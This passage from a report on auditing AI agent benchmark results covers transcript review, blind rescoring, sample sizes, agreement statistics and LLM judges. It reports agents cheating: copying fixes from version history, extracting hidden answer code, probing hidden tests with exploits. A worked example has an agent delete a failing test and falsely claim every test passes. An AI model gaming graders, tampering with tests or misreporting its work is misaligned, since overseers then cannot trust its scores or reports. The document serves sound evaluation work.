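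CAISI presents all these figures as lower bounds. A reviewer who reads only a few transcripts could easily miss cheating at these rates. If 0.3% of logs contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one case, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance.

### Is log analysis necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an agent credibly without analysing its logs. The argument has four premises:

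1. People use benchmark scores to decide whether to release, fund or deploy an agent.
2. In doing so, they infer that the agent has the skill being tested, that the skill will carry over to real use, and that the agent is safe to deploy.
3. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score showing it. An agent can pass by copying a fix from a project's history, or take a harmful step on the way to a correct answer.
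4. Only the logs reveal when this has happened.

The first three premises are well supported, but the fourth is too strong. A company can learn whether an agent is useful by trying it with real customers, and an auditor can find errors in an answer key by reading it. Kirgis and colleagues also count the task instructions and the final submission as part of the log, which makes it easier to claim that every check depends on logs. The premise is much more convincing for questions about how an agent reached its answer, because a grader that sees only the final answer cannot distinguish an agent that solved the problem from one that copied the solution.

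Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead of reading logs. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and CAISI's experience supports them. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up exploits, but it required them to use the specified vulnerability only after transcripts showed agents crashing the server by other means. Better benchmarks reduce faults, but evaluators need the logs to find out what to improve.

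Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. This is a good answer when an agent finds the solution on a web page about the test, because no such page will exist for a new problem. It is weaker when the shortcut would also work in real life. For example, an attacker who wants to disable a server may not care which method the agent uses. So not every shortcut invalidates a success, but an evaluator still has to read the log to know which kind the agent took.

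The same objectors suggest separate tests for costly or dangerous actions. Kirgis and colleagues do not address this suggestion directly. Separate tests would help, but would cover only the dangers their designers had thought of.

The last objection is that LLM judges also make mistakes, so someone has to evaluate the judges, and then whoever evaluates them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is easier than completing a long task, and that imperfect analysis is still useful. Their re-check of τ-Bench Airline only partly supports this. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks the team considered faulty, but also flagged 12 the team considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Judges with this record can help decide what a person should read, but should not make the final decision. Having people check a sample limits the problem but doesn't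 remove it, because human reviewers also disagree.

The objectors also say that log analysis is expensive. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a judge check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, and probably less because many were shorter. A government institute can afford that, but the cost rises with every additional question.

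### What evaluators should record and disclose

Official guidance now covers much of the checklist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and any LLM judge, and to record the model version, the hosting company, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code. The hosting company matters because two companies can run the same model with different limits on text length or at different numerical precision, which can change its abilities.

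The network also asks evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. Evaluators should adjust prompts on one part of the test and report results from another, which prevents the inflated score in the ten-prompt example. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of models. The network leaves the additional problems of agent evaluations to other documents, although it notes that many of the same practices apply.

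Keeping a record is different from publishing it. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website from the same network, deals with publication. At a minimum, it asks evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results
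- any conflicts of interest.

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge should also publish the judge's prompt and model version, and state to what extent people checked its decisions. The minimum list does not mention excluded runs or discarded settings, so an evaluator could meet it and still report only the best of ten attempts.

### Redaction and restricted access

Some details are unsafe to publish. The Canadian post gives three examples: datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a future model's training data. It suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need full details to fix a weakness.

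Redaction limits what outsiders can check. UK AISI withheld the names of the nine models and the exact system prompt, because publishing the prompt could affect future evaluations. It did say that the prompt was 144 words long, listed the available tools and told the agent to work without help. Outsiders can learn from the study that refusals distort scores, but they cannot repeat it with the same models or find out whether the wording of the system prompt contributed to B4's refusals.

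If an evaluator cannot publish everything, CAISI suggests sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks. The reviewer should choose the subset or draw it at random, because the evaluator could leave out embarrassing cases. If sharing a subset is also impossible, CAISI recommends publishing the settings and the method of reviewing transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest, though this depends on what access rights those evaluators have. Evaluators should also mark each redaction so that a reviewer does not mistake it for a gap in the log.

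Public logs let people investigate problems that nobody knew about when the evaluation was run. The SWE-bench project publishes logs from the systems on its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, they were able to assess the effect on earlier results.

### Whether a log is complete and unaltered

A reviewer can detect changes to a file by comparing its current hash with the original. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents, and changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. The method works only if someone saved the original hash soon after the run and kept it out of the evaluator's control. Otherwise, an evaluator who altered the file could replace the original hash with a new one.

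Public repositories offer some of this protection. In Every Eval Ever, nobody can change a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors correct or retract mistakes openly, and conflicting results remain side by side. These rules protect records only after acceptance. The project's automatic checks look for formatting errors, missing files and duplicates, so a false record in the right format could pass.

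A reviewer cannot use fingerprints to detect a run that was never logged. To do that, the reviewer needs something to compare the log with, such as a plan that the evaluator registered before starting. If the plan specifies five attempts at each of 200 tasks, the reviewer should expect 1,000 transcripts. Such plans are rare in public records, and Reuel and colleagues found no benchmark record that linked to one.

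Reviewers can also compare the transcripts with usage records from the company that hosts the model. Suppose the transcripts account for two billion tokens but the evaluator's bill shows three billion. The extra billion may come from debugging, in which case the evaluator should be able to produce the logs of those runs. If it can't, it may have left out results. This check is much weaker when a developer tests its own model on its own computers, because the developer controls the usage records as well as the logs.

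## Confirming the scores

Once the logs are complete, a second evaluator can check whether each transcript deserves its grade. Few reviewers have time to read every transcript, so most work from a sample:

1. Draw a random sample of logs.
2. Remove the original scores and anything that would reveal them.
3. Score the sample again under the same rubric.
4. Measure how often the two sets of scores agree.
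5. Adjudicate each disagreement and record the reason for the decision.
6. Correct the errors. If the cause is a faulty grader or answer key, repair it and re-score every log, including those outside the sample.
7. Report the original and corrected scores together, with the number of logs checked.

*DynamicDx* (2026), a test of how well AI systems diagnose patients from video, used the first four steps to check a model that graded the answers. For one stage of the test, it drew 100 responses at random. For the other, a human reviewer regraded all 71 diagnoses that one model had made from video, with the same rubric and the same information hidden. The human and the model grader agreed on 65 of the 71 (92%). On the other six, their grades differed by one level on a three-level scale of "accurate", "partial" and "not accurate".

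The adjudicator should be someone who gave neither score. Having them check some of the agreements is also worthwhile, since two raters can make the same mistake. The recorded reasons matter because different problems need different fixes. A careless slip needs one corrected grade, a wrong answer key affects every attempt at the task, and an ambiguous rubric may need rewriting before anyone scores again.

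Reported agreement should be measured before the raters discuss their scores. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes a set of machine-written summaries on which agreement among expert raters rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reader who saw only the second figure would overestimate how well the experts agreed when they first applied the rubric.

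### Hiding the first score

A reviewer who knows that a transcript passed tends to look for reasons why it passed. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier judgement "anchoring". Long transcripts make it worse, because they usually contain some evidence for either grade. Agreeing with the original grade is also less work, since a reviewer who overturns it has to explain why.

Anchoring can make a review look better than it is. Suppose 8 of 100 grades are wrong, and a reviewer who could not see the grades would catch all 8. If seeing the grades leads the reviewer to accept half of the errors, the reviewer catches only 4, and agreement with the original grades rises from 92% to 96%.

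*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls a check "endorsement" if the reviewer can see the verdict and "measurement" if not. Some checks can only be endorsement. In one part of the study, the reviewer had to see the fact a model had extracted to judge whether the extraction was correct. In another, the reviewer rated severity without seeing the machine's grade or knowing which items the two graders had disagreed about.

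A reviewer who knows that a log is in dispute will expect to find something wrong with it, so reviewers should receive disputed and ordinary logs mixed in random order. The logs should also omit the model's name and the first grader's explanation, because either can suggest the grade.

If there are two new raters, each should finish before seeing the other's work. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026), a study of how agents use stored information, two annotators separately labelled the same 207 items without seeing the existing labels. The team locked both sets of labels before comparing them, so neither annotator could revise an answer to match the other's.

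The re-check of τ-Bench Airline by Kirgis and colleagues was not blind in this sense. LLM judges produced an initial list of faulty tasks, and the team then checked each task by hand. The judges' rubric applied only to failed runs, so it also revealed the original grade to any judge that followed it. Some of the agreement between the team and its LLM judges may therefore reflect the team accepting the judges' verdicts rather than reaching its own. The comparison with Amazon's team is more independent, because Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's work only after finishing their own.

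### How many logs to check

If a share *p* of the grades is wrong, the chance that *n* random logs contain no wrong grade is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer. A reviewer may also miss the mistake in a wrongly graded log, so the last column of the table assumes that the reviewer recognises only 80% of errors.

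| Share of grades that are wrong | Logs needed to meet an error | Logs needed if the reviewer notices 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

If a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen logs and every grade is right, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A set of 1,000 logs could still contain almost 50 wrong grades.

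The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the whole set. If an evaluation has only 200 logs and two of them have wrong grades, the reviewer needs to check 155 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue. A wrong answer key can cause scoring errors in all five attempts at a task, so reading a second attempt adds little. One attempt from each of 59 tasks is a much better sample than every attempt at 12 tasks.

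A reviewer needs many more logs to estimate how common errors are than to find a single error. It takes roughly 456 logs to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

### Surprising and high-stakes results

A random sample consists mostly of routine results, so a reviewer should add extra logs where an error is more likely or would do more damage. These include successes on tasks that no other agent has solved, failures on easy tasks, and results that determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. If there are only a few such logs, the reviewer should read them all. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, a pattern that real difficulty seldom produces.

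Oversampling surprising logs distorts the overall error rate unless the reviewer corrects for it. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 logs, of which 50 are surprising. The reviewer reads all 50 and finds 10 wrong grades, then reads 95 of the 950 ordinary logs and finds two. The raw error rate is 12 out of 145, or 8.3%. But each ordinary log in the sample represents ten in the full set, so the estimated total is 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 wrong grades, or 3.0% of all logs.

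The weighted estimate is still rough, because two thirds of it comes from two errors. A 95% interval runs from about 1% to 8%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same approach on a larger scale. Automated scanners flag suspicious transcripts, people check a sample from different groups of transcripts, and the researchers adjust the final rates to account for how they chose the sample.

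Evaluators also weight the overall score when they choose how many tasks of each kind to include. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reproduce the central results of 100 machine-learning papers from one conference. They chose almost equal numbers of papers from three groups to measure each group equally well. The best agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 9 of 33 that lacked the trained model, and 4 of 33 that lacked code, for a total of 27%.

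In the team's survey of the conference, the three groups made up 33%, 44% and 13% of papers, and the rest were unsuitable. Weighting the agent's results by these shares gives

(0.33 × 41.2% + 0.44 × 27.3% + 0.13 × 12.1%)/0.90 ≈ 30%

The difference is small here because the largest group's success rate is near the middle. The benchmark excludes papers that need a lot of computing power, so even 30% is not quite the rate for the whole conference.

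### Cohen's kappa on the airline tasks

Raw agreement can be high even when raters are guessing. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. By chance they would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

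On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues and Amazon's team agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so *P*ₒ is 0.82. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 50% of the tasks as flawed and Amazon flagged 48%. By chance, both would flag a task 0.50 × 0.48 = 24% of the time, and neither would flag it 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of the time. *P*ₑ is therefore 0.50, and

κ = (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The same calculation works for every pair of evaluators in the re-check:

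| Pair | Both flagged | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged | Neither flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, Amazon | 20 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Amazon, GPT-5 | 22 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Amazon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 82% | 0.64 |
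| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 80% | 0.54 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with both Kirgis and colleagues and GPT-5 on 80% of the tasks, but its kappa with GPT-5 is lower. The two models each flagged about two thirds of the tasks, so they would agree more often by chance.

With only 50 tasks, these values are imprecise. An approximate standard error for kappa is √(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ)/*n*)/(1 − *P*ₑ), which is 0.11 for the two human teams and gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.85. The interval for agreement between GPT-5 and Kirgis and colleagues is about 0.19 to 0.69, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

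There is no agreed standard for a good kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that researchers often use a scale with labels such as "moderate" and "substantial", but that its thresholds are disputed. The two human teams would have missed the *EEFA* framework's target of 0.70, even though both examined the tasks by hand. Their disagreement is a reason to look again at the nine disputed tasks, but does not show that either team was careless.

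Both teams flagged the same 20 tasks, and only one team flagged each of another nine. These disagreements affect the score, since average pass^5 roughly doubled once Kirgis and colleagues left out the tasks they judged flawed. A review panel could have ruled on the nine disputed tasks and also reported pass^5 with only the 20 agreed tasks removed and with all 29 removed.

Removing flawed tasks also changes what the benchmark covers, so repairing them is better where possible. Where the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, a reviewer could correct the key and re-score the existing logs. But someone would have to rewrite ambiguous instructions and rerun the agents, because the saved conversations followed the unclear version.

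### Agreement on rare behaviour

Kappa is hard to interpret when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts to see whether an agent tried to switch off its monitoring. Both flag one transcript, each flags one that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 97. They agree on 98% of transcripts. Each rater flagged 2%, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

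The data don't show that the rubric is excellent, despite the 98% agreement, or that it is mediocre, despite the kappa of 0.49. If both raters had missed the one transcript they both flagged, agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would fall to −0.01. Kappa depends too heavily on that transcript to tell us much about the raters.

Kappa also changes with how common the behaviour is, even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the other transcripts, with independent errors. Their expected kappa is 0.72 if half of the transcripts contain the behaviour, but 0.23 if only 2% do. Comparing a kappa for frequent refusals with one for rare sabotage is therefore misleading.

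The most useful thing to report is the four counts: both flagged, only the first rater, only the second, and neither. Readers can calculate any statistic they want from these. Reviewers can also report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged transcripts. If *a* is the number that both flagged and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one flagged, positive agreement is

2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*)

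In the example this is 2/4, or 50%, while the matching figure for unflagged transcripts is 99%. The raters therefore agree about ordinary transcripts but not about the cases the review is meant to find.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when one label is much more common than the other. It estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of transcripts that the raters flag. AC1 is 0.98 both in the example and in the version where the raters never flag the same transcript, so it is a poor choice on its own if the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

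Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from pairing all the labels at random. In the example, the raters disagree on 2% of the transcripts, and 4 of their 200 labels are flags. *D*ₑ is therefore 2 × 4 × 196/(200 × 199), or 0.039, and alpha is 0.49. Alpha has the same problem with rare behaviour as kappa.

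Alpha is more useful for review panels because it works with any number of raters, allows for members who each read only some of the logs, and can treat a one-point difference on a scale as less serious than a four-point difference. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the raters' labels before estimating chance agreement. James writes that the two are equal, but for the labels from GPT-5 and from Kirgis and colleagues, alpha is 0.42 and kappa is 0.44.

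No formula makes up for having only three flagged transcripts. It is better to find more cases, for example by having the raters label a mix of random transcripts and ones that a keyword search or an LLM judge has picked out. The reviewer should then report how the sample was built, because agreement on it will differ from agreement on all the logs. If more cases are unavailable, a cautious team can decline to rely on the label. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* does this with one of its four labels, despite high raw agreement on it.

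### LLM judges as second evaluators

An LLM judge can apply a rubric to every log, so sampling matters less. But the judge makes mistakes, and the usual way to measure them is to compare its labels with human ones. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it flags.

Measured against the labels from Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 identified flawed airline tasks with 66% precision and 92% recall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 73% and 96%, and Amazon's human team with 83% and 80%. The two model judges missed fewer flawed tasks than the human team but raised more false alarms.

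For screening, recall matters most. A person who read only the 33 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged would have skipped 17 tasks, one of which was flawed. If the judge's labels change the score directly, precision matters much more. Dropping every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

Some of these false alarms may be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 tasks that Amazon flagged, including the four that Kirgis and colleagues had passed. So another human team agreed with the model on four of its nine apparent mistakes. If those four tasks are flawed, the model's precision is 28 out of 33, or 85%. Precision and recall are only as accurate as the reference labels, which is a good reason to resolve disagreements about the labels before calculating them.

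A second LLM judge is only a partial safeguard. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged at least six of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, so requiring the two judges to agree would not have removed those flags.

Precision also falls when real cases are less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 96% of the flawed tasks and 36% of the sound ones. At those rates, on a benchmark with 50 flawed tasks and 450 sound ones, it would correctly flag 48 tasks and wrongly flag 162, for a precision of 23%. Kirgis and colleagues advise validating a judge on a balanced set of examples not used to write the rubric. A balanced set measures recall well, but the precision needs reweighting to match the real mix of cases.

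#### Does the judge agree with itself?

A judge should also give the same answer when it grades the same transcript twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges, three times each with identical settings, and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

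Turning off the randomness in the model's output makes the judge's verdicts repeatable but no more accurate. On the summaries, all three models were slightly less accurate without randomness than in an average single run with it. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

Those models are now old, and recent judges can be much more consistent. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), two Claude models graded the same answers without knowing which system had produced them. When they later regraded a sample, each matched its own earlier pass or fail verdicts in 97% to 100% of cases. Agreement between the two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.86 to 0.95. The tasks differed from Haldar and Hockenmaier's, so the difference in consistency cannot be attributed to better models alone.

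High agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper notes that both judges and the model that wrote the questions belong to the Claude family, so they could share a misunderstanding. A judge can also be consistently biased. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of position bias, where a judge favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the order of the answers would reveal this bias, but repeating the test in the same order would not.

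### Recomputing a reported number

So far the second evaluator has judged transcripts. If the result is a number that the agent calculated, the evaluator can often recalculate it from the agent's saved outputs, without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM around such a check. Each agent has to reproduce one specified result, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the transcript and saved files and treats the agent's final report as a list of unverified claims. It then works through the evidence:

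- It traces each reported number to the run that produced it.
- It checks that the run used the right method, data and scale.
- If the records leave a claim unsettled, it writes its own scoring script and recalculates the number from the raw outputs.

The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10 without repeating the experiment, and a score of at least 8 counts as a reproduction. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, sets the score to zero. The team fixed the rubric before grading began so that all agents faced the same standard.

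The agents' own reports both overstated and understated their success. Across all 400 combinations of agent and paper, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, so a reviewer who checked only the claimed successes would have missed at least eight.

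Three people also scored the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. The team compared the verdicts with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The result was 0.82. If the human graders also confirmed 73 reproductions, they and the auditor would have confirmed about 60 of the same ones, and each would have confirmed about 13 that the other rejected. They would agree on about 93% of all runs, mostly because both rejected most of them, but each would reject nearly a fifth of the reproductions the other confirmed.

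Only one person graded each run, so nobody knows how often the human graders would have disagreed. An F1 of 0.82 may be close to the best two careful people could achieve, or well below it. Having a second person regrade 100 of the runs would have helped answer this.

Recalculation also cannot explain every miss. In 76 runs the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the permitted range. The cause could be a subtle mistake by the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the original paper. Someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

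### Correcting the score

CORE-Bench, the test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, shows how a small grading rule can cause a large error. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's team, separates the effects of scaffold and grading on Claude Opus 4.5's score. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. The 17% underestimate that Kirgis and colleagues report is therefore 17 percentage points.

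The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula gives the average ± 4.97*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation. Some tasks give exactly the same result every time, so *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. The grader then rejected correct answers that differed from it only by rounding.

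Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. In all, the team manually regraded Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct. It removed a ninth task because the original paper's code relied on a dataset that is no longer online.

The team missed these problems when it built the benchmark because the best agent then scored only about 20%. Stronger agents reached the affected answers more often, sometimes by a correct method the team had not expected. Reviewers should therefore repeat the launch review when scores approach the top, paying particular attention to the tasks that strong agents still fail.

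Successes need checking too, because reviewing only failures can only raise the score. According to the CORE-Bench team, τ-Bench at one time counted empty responses as successes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that in the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench, agents could often read the answer in the supplied code or results files without doing the intended work.

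METR has found scoring errors in its own tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They do not say whether this means 16 percentage points or 16% of the score. When METR enlarged the task set for its time-horizon measurements, it also removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53, usually because of confusing instructions, opportunities for reward hacking or scoring errors.

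Corrections like these make old and new scores hard to compare. The best solution is to re-score the stored logs of earlier models with the corrected grader. The CORE-Bench post describes manual checks of Opus 4.5's answers only, and other agents may have lost credit to the same bugs. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, notes that manual scoring fixed some errors. Opus 4.5's score of 78%, not 95%, is the right one to compare with the score of an agent that was scored by the old grader.

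## Interpreting behaviour consistently across evaluators

Evaluators can agree on every event in a transcript and still disagree about what to call it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug so that all 40 of a program's tests pass. After the agent changes the code, one test still fails. The agent deletes that test and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The log contains the delete command and the final message, so nobody disputes these events. But evaluators could record the behaviour as:

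- an error, because the agent thought the test was out of date and judged badly
- exploiting the grader, because the agent got a passing result without doing the work
- deception, because the agent knew the bug remained and led the user to believe otherwise.

The label affects how a developer responds. For an error, they might improve the agent's programming, and for an exploit, they might stop agents from editing tests. Deception is more worrying because it casts doubt on the agent's other reports, including reports on work that has no tests. A low kappa would show that the evaluators disagree about cases like this, but it wouldn't show why they disagree.

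### Written rules for the deleted test

A rule based on the observable act might read: "Record a violation if the agent deletes, disables or weakens a test, unless the user asked for this." Evaluators only have to find the command and read the user's instructions, so they should nearly always agree. However, the rule treats an honest mistake the same way as a cover-up.

A rule based on knowledge might read: "Record deception if the log shows that the agent knew its report was false." The agent's private reasoning may settle this, for instance if the agent wrote that the bug was still there. A failed test run just before the deletion is weaker evidence, since the agent may have thought the test was wrong. Evaluators will disagree more often under this rule, and some logs contain no reasoning.

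A rule based on the effect on the user might be: "Record a misleading report if someone who read only the final message would believe something false about the work." Evaluators don't have to judge the agent's motives, but they do have to imagine how a reader would understand the message. They would probably agree about the original message. They might disagree if the agent had written "all remaining tests pass", which would make an experienced programmer suspicious but might reassure a beginner.

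The act rule is the best of these for making evaluators converge, but it cannot identify deception. A rubric can therefore record the act, the evidence of knowledge and the effect separately, and then derive the label from the combination:

| What the log shows | Unrequested deletion? | Evidence that the agent knew the bug remained? | Misleading report? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that the bug remains, deletes the test and reports success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deception |
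| The agent writes that the test is out of date, deletes it and reports success | Yes | No | Yes | Error |
| The agent writes that the bug remains, deletes the test and tells the user both facts | Yes | Yes | No | Exploiting the grader, openly |
| The agent deletes the test without recorded reasoning and reports success | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Misleading report, motive not established |

If two raters choose different labels, they can look along the row to find where they disagree. The last row lets raters record that evidence is missing, so they don't have to guess.

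Published definitions of cheating mostly leave out motive. METR (2026) defines cheating on its own tasks as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. CAISI's definition depends on the gap between a task's purpose and its implementation. Neither mentions intent, which makes both easier to apply, but they could still give different answers here. If the instructions do not mention deleting tests, an evaluator could argue that the agent broke no rule and exploited no bug, so METR's definition does not apply. CAISI's definition would cover the deletion if the grader runs only the tests that remain. Evaluators can prevent this disagreement by stating in the task whether agents may change the tests.

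### One model with three time horizons

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

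| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ because evaluators can score cheating in different ways. Suppose a model attempts 60 long tasks. It cheats on 30 and attempts the rest honestly, solving 20 and failing 10. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 83% if the evaluator counts cheating as success.

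Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it did not demonstrate. Discarding the cheating attempts makes sense only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, and it also removes data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

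The choice also affects how the model ranks. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would appear far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators who define cheating the same way could therefore find different rates if their instructions differ.

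### Training raters to apply the same standard

A written definition still leaves room for interpretation, so evaluators usually need practice and later checks as well. A thorough procedure has six steps:

1. Define each behaviour by things that a rater can find in the log.
2. Add anchor examples, which are transcripts with agreed labels. The most useful ones come in pairs that fall just on either side of the line.
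3. Have all raters label the same practice transcripts separately, then discuss the differences and rewrite unclear rules.
4. Test the revised rubric on new transcripts, because the raters already know the agreed answers to the old ones.
5. During the main scoring, give some of the transcripts to more than one rater.
6. Mix in transcripts that the raters scored weeks earlier, without telling them. If a rater's labels have changed, that rater's standard may have drifted.

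Anchor examples from clear cases are of little help if the important behaviour is ambiguous. Agustin (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants*, tested a prototype meant to help people interpret a text without doing the interpreting for them. The test used the same ten prompts for each of twelve texts, with growing pressure to provide shortcuts. The assistant rarely failed outright. Its most serious weaknesses were in intermediate cases, where it stayed close to the text but took over too much of the reader's work. Agustin reports that the scoring was also unstable where support and substitution were hard to tell apart, so the rubric was least dependable for the behaviour that mattered most.

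### Telling a strict reviewer from a worse agent

If reviewers change during a long evaluation, a difference in how strictly they score can look like a change in the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper from October, measured this effect for an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. They scored each interview on nine groups of items, such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation.

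The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

Reviewer A scored some recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. Within a batch, A and B judged the same version of the agent, so a consistent gap between their scores reflects a difference between the reviewers. B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

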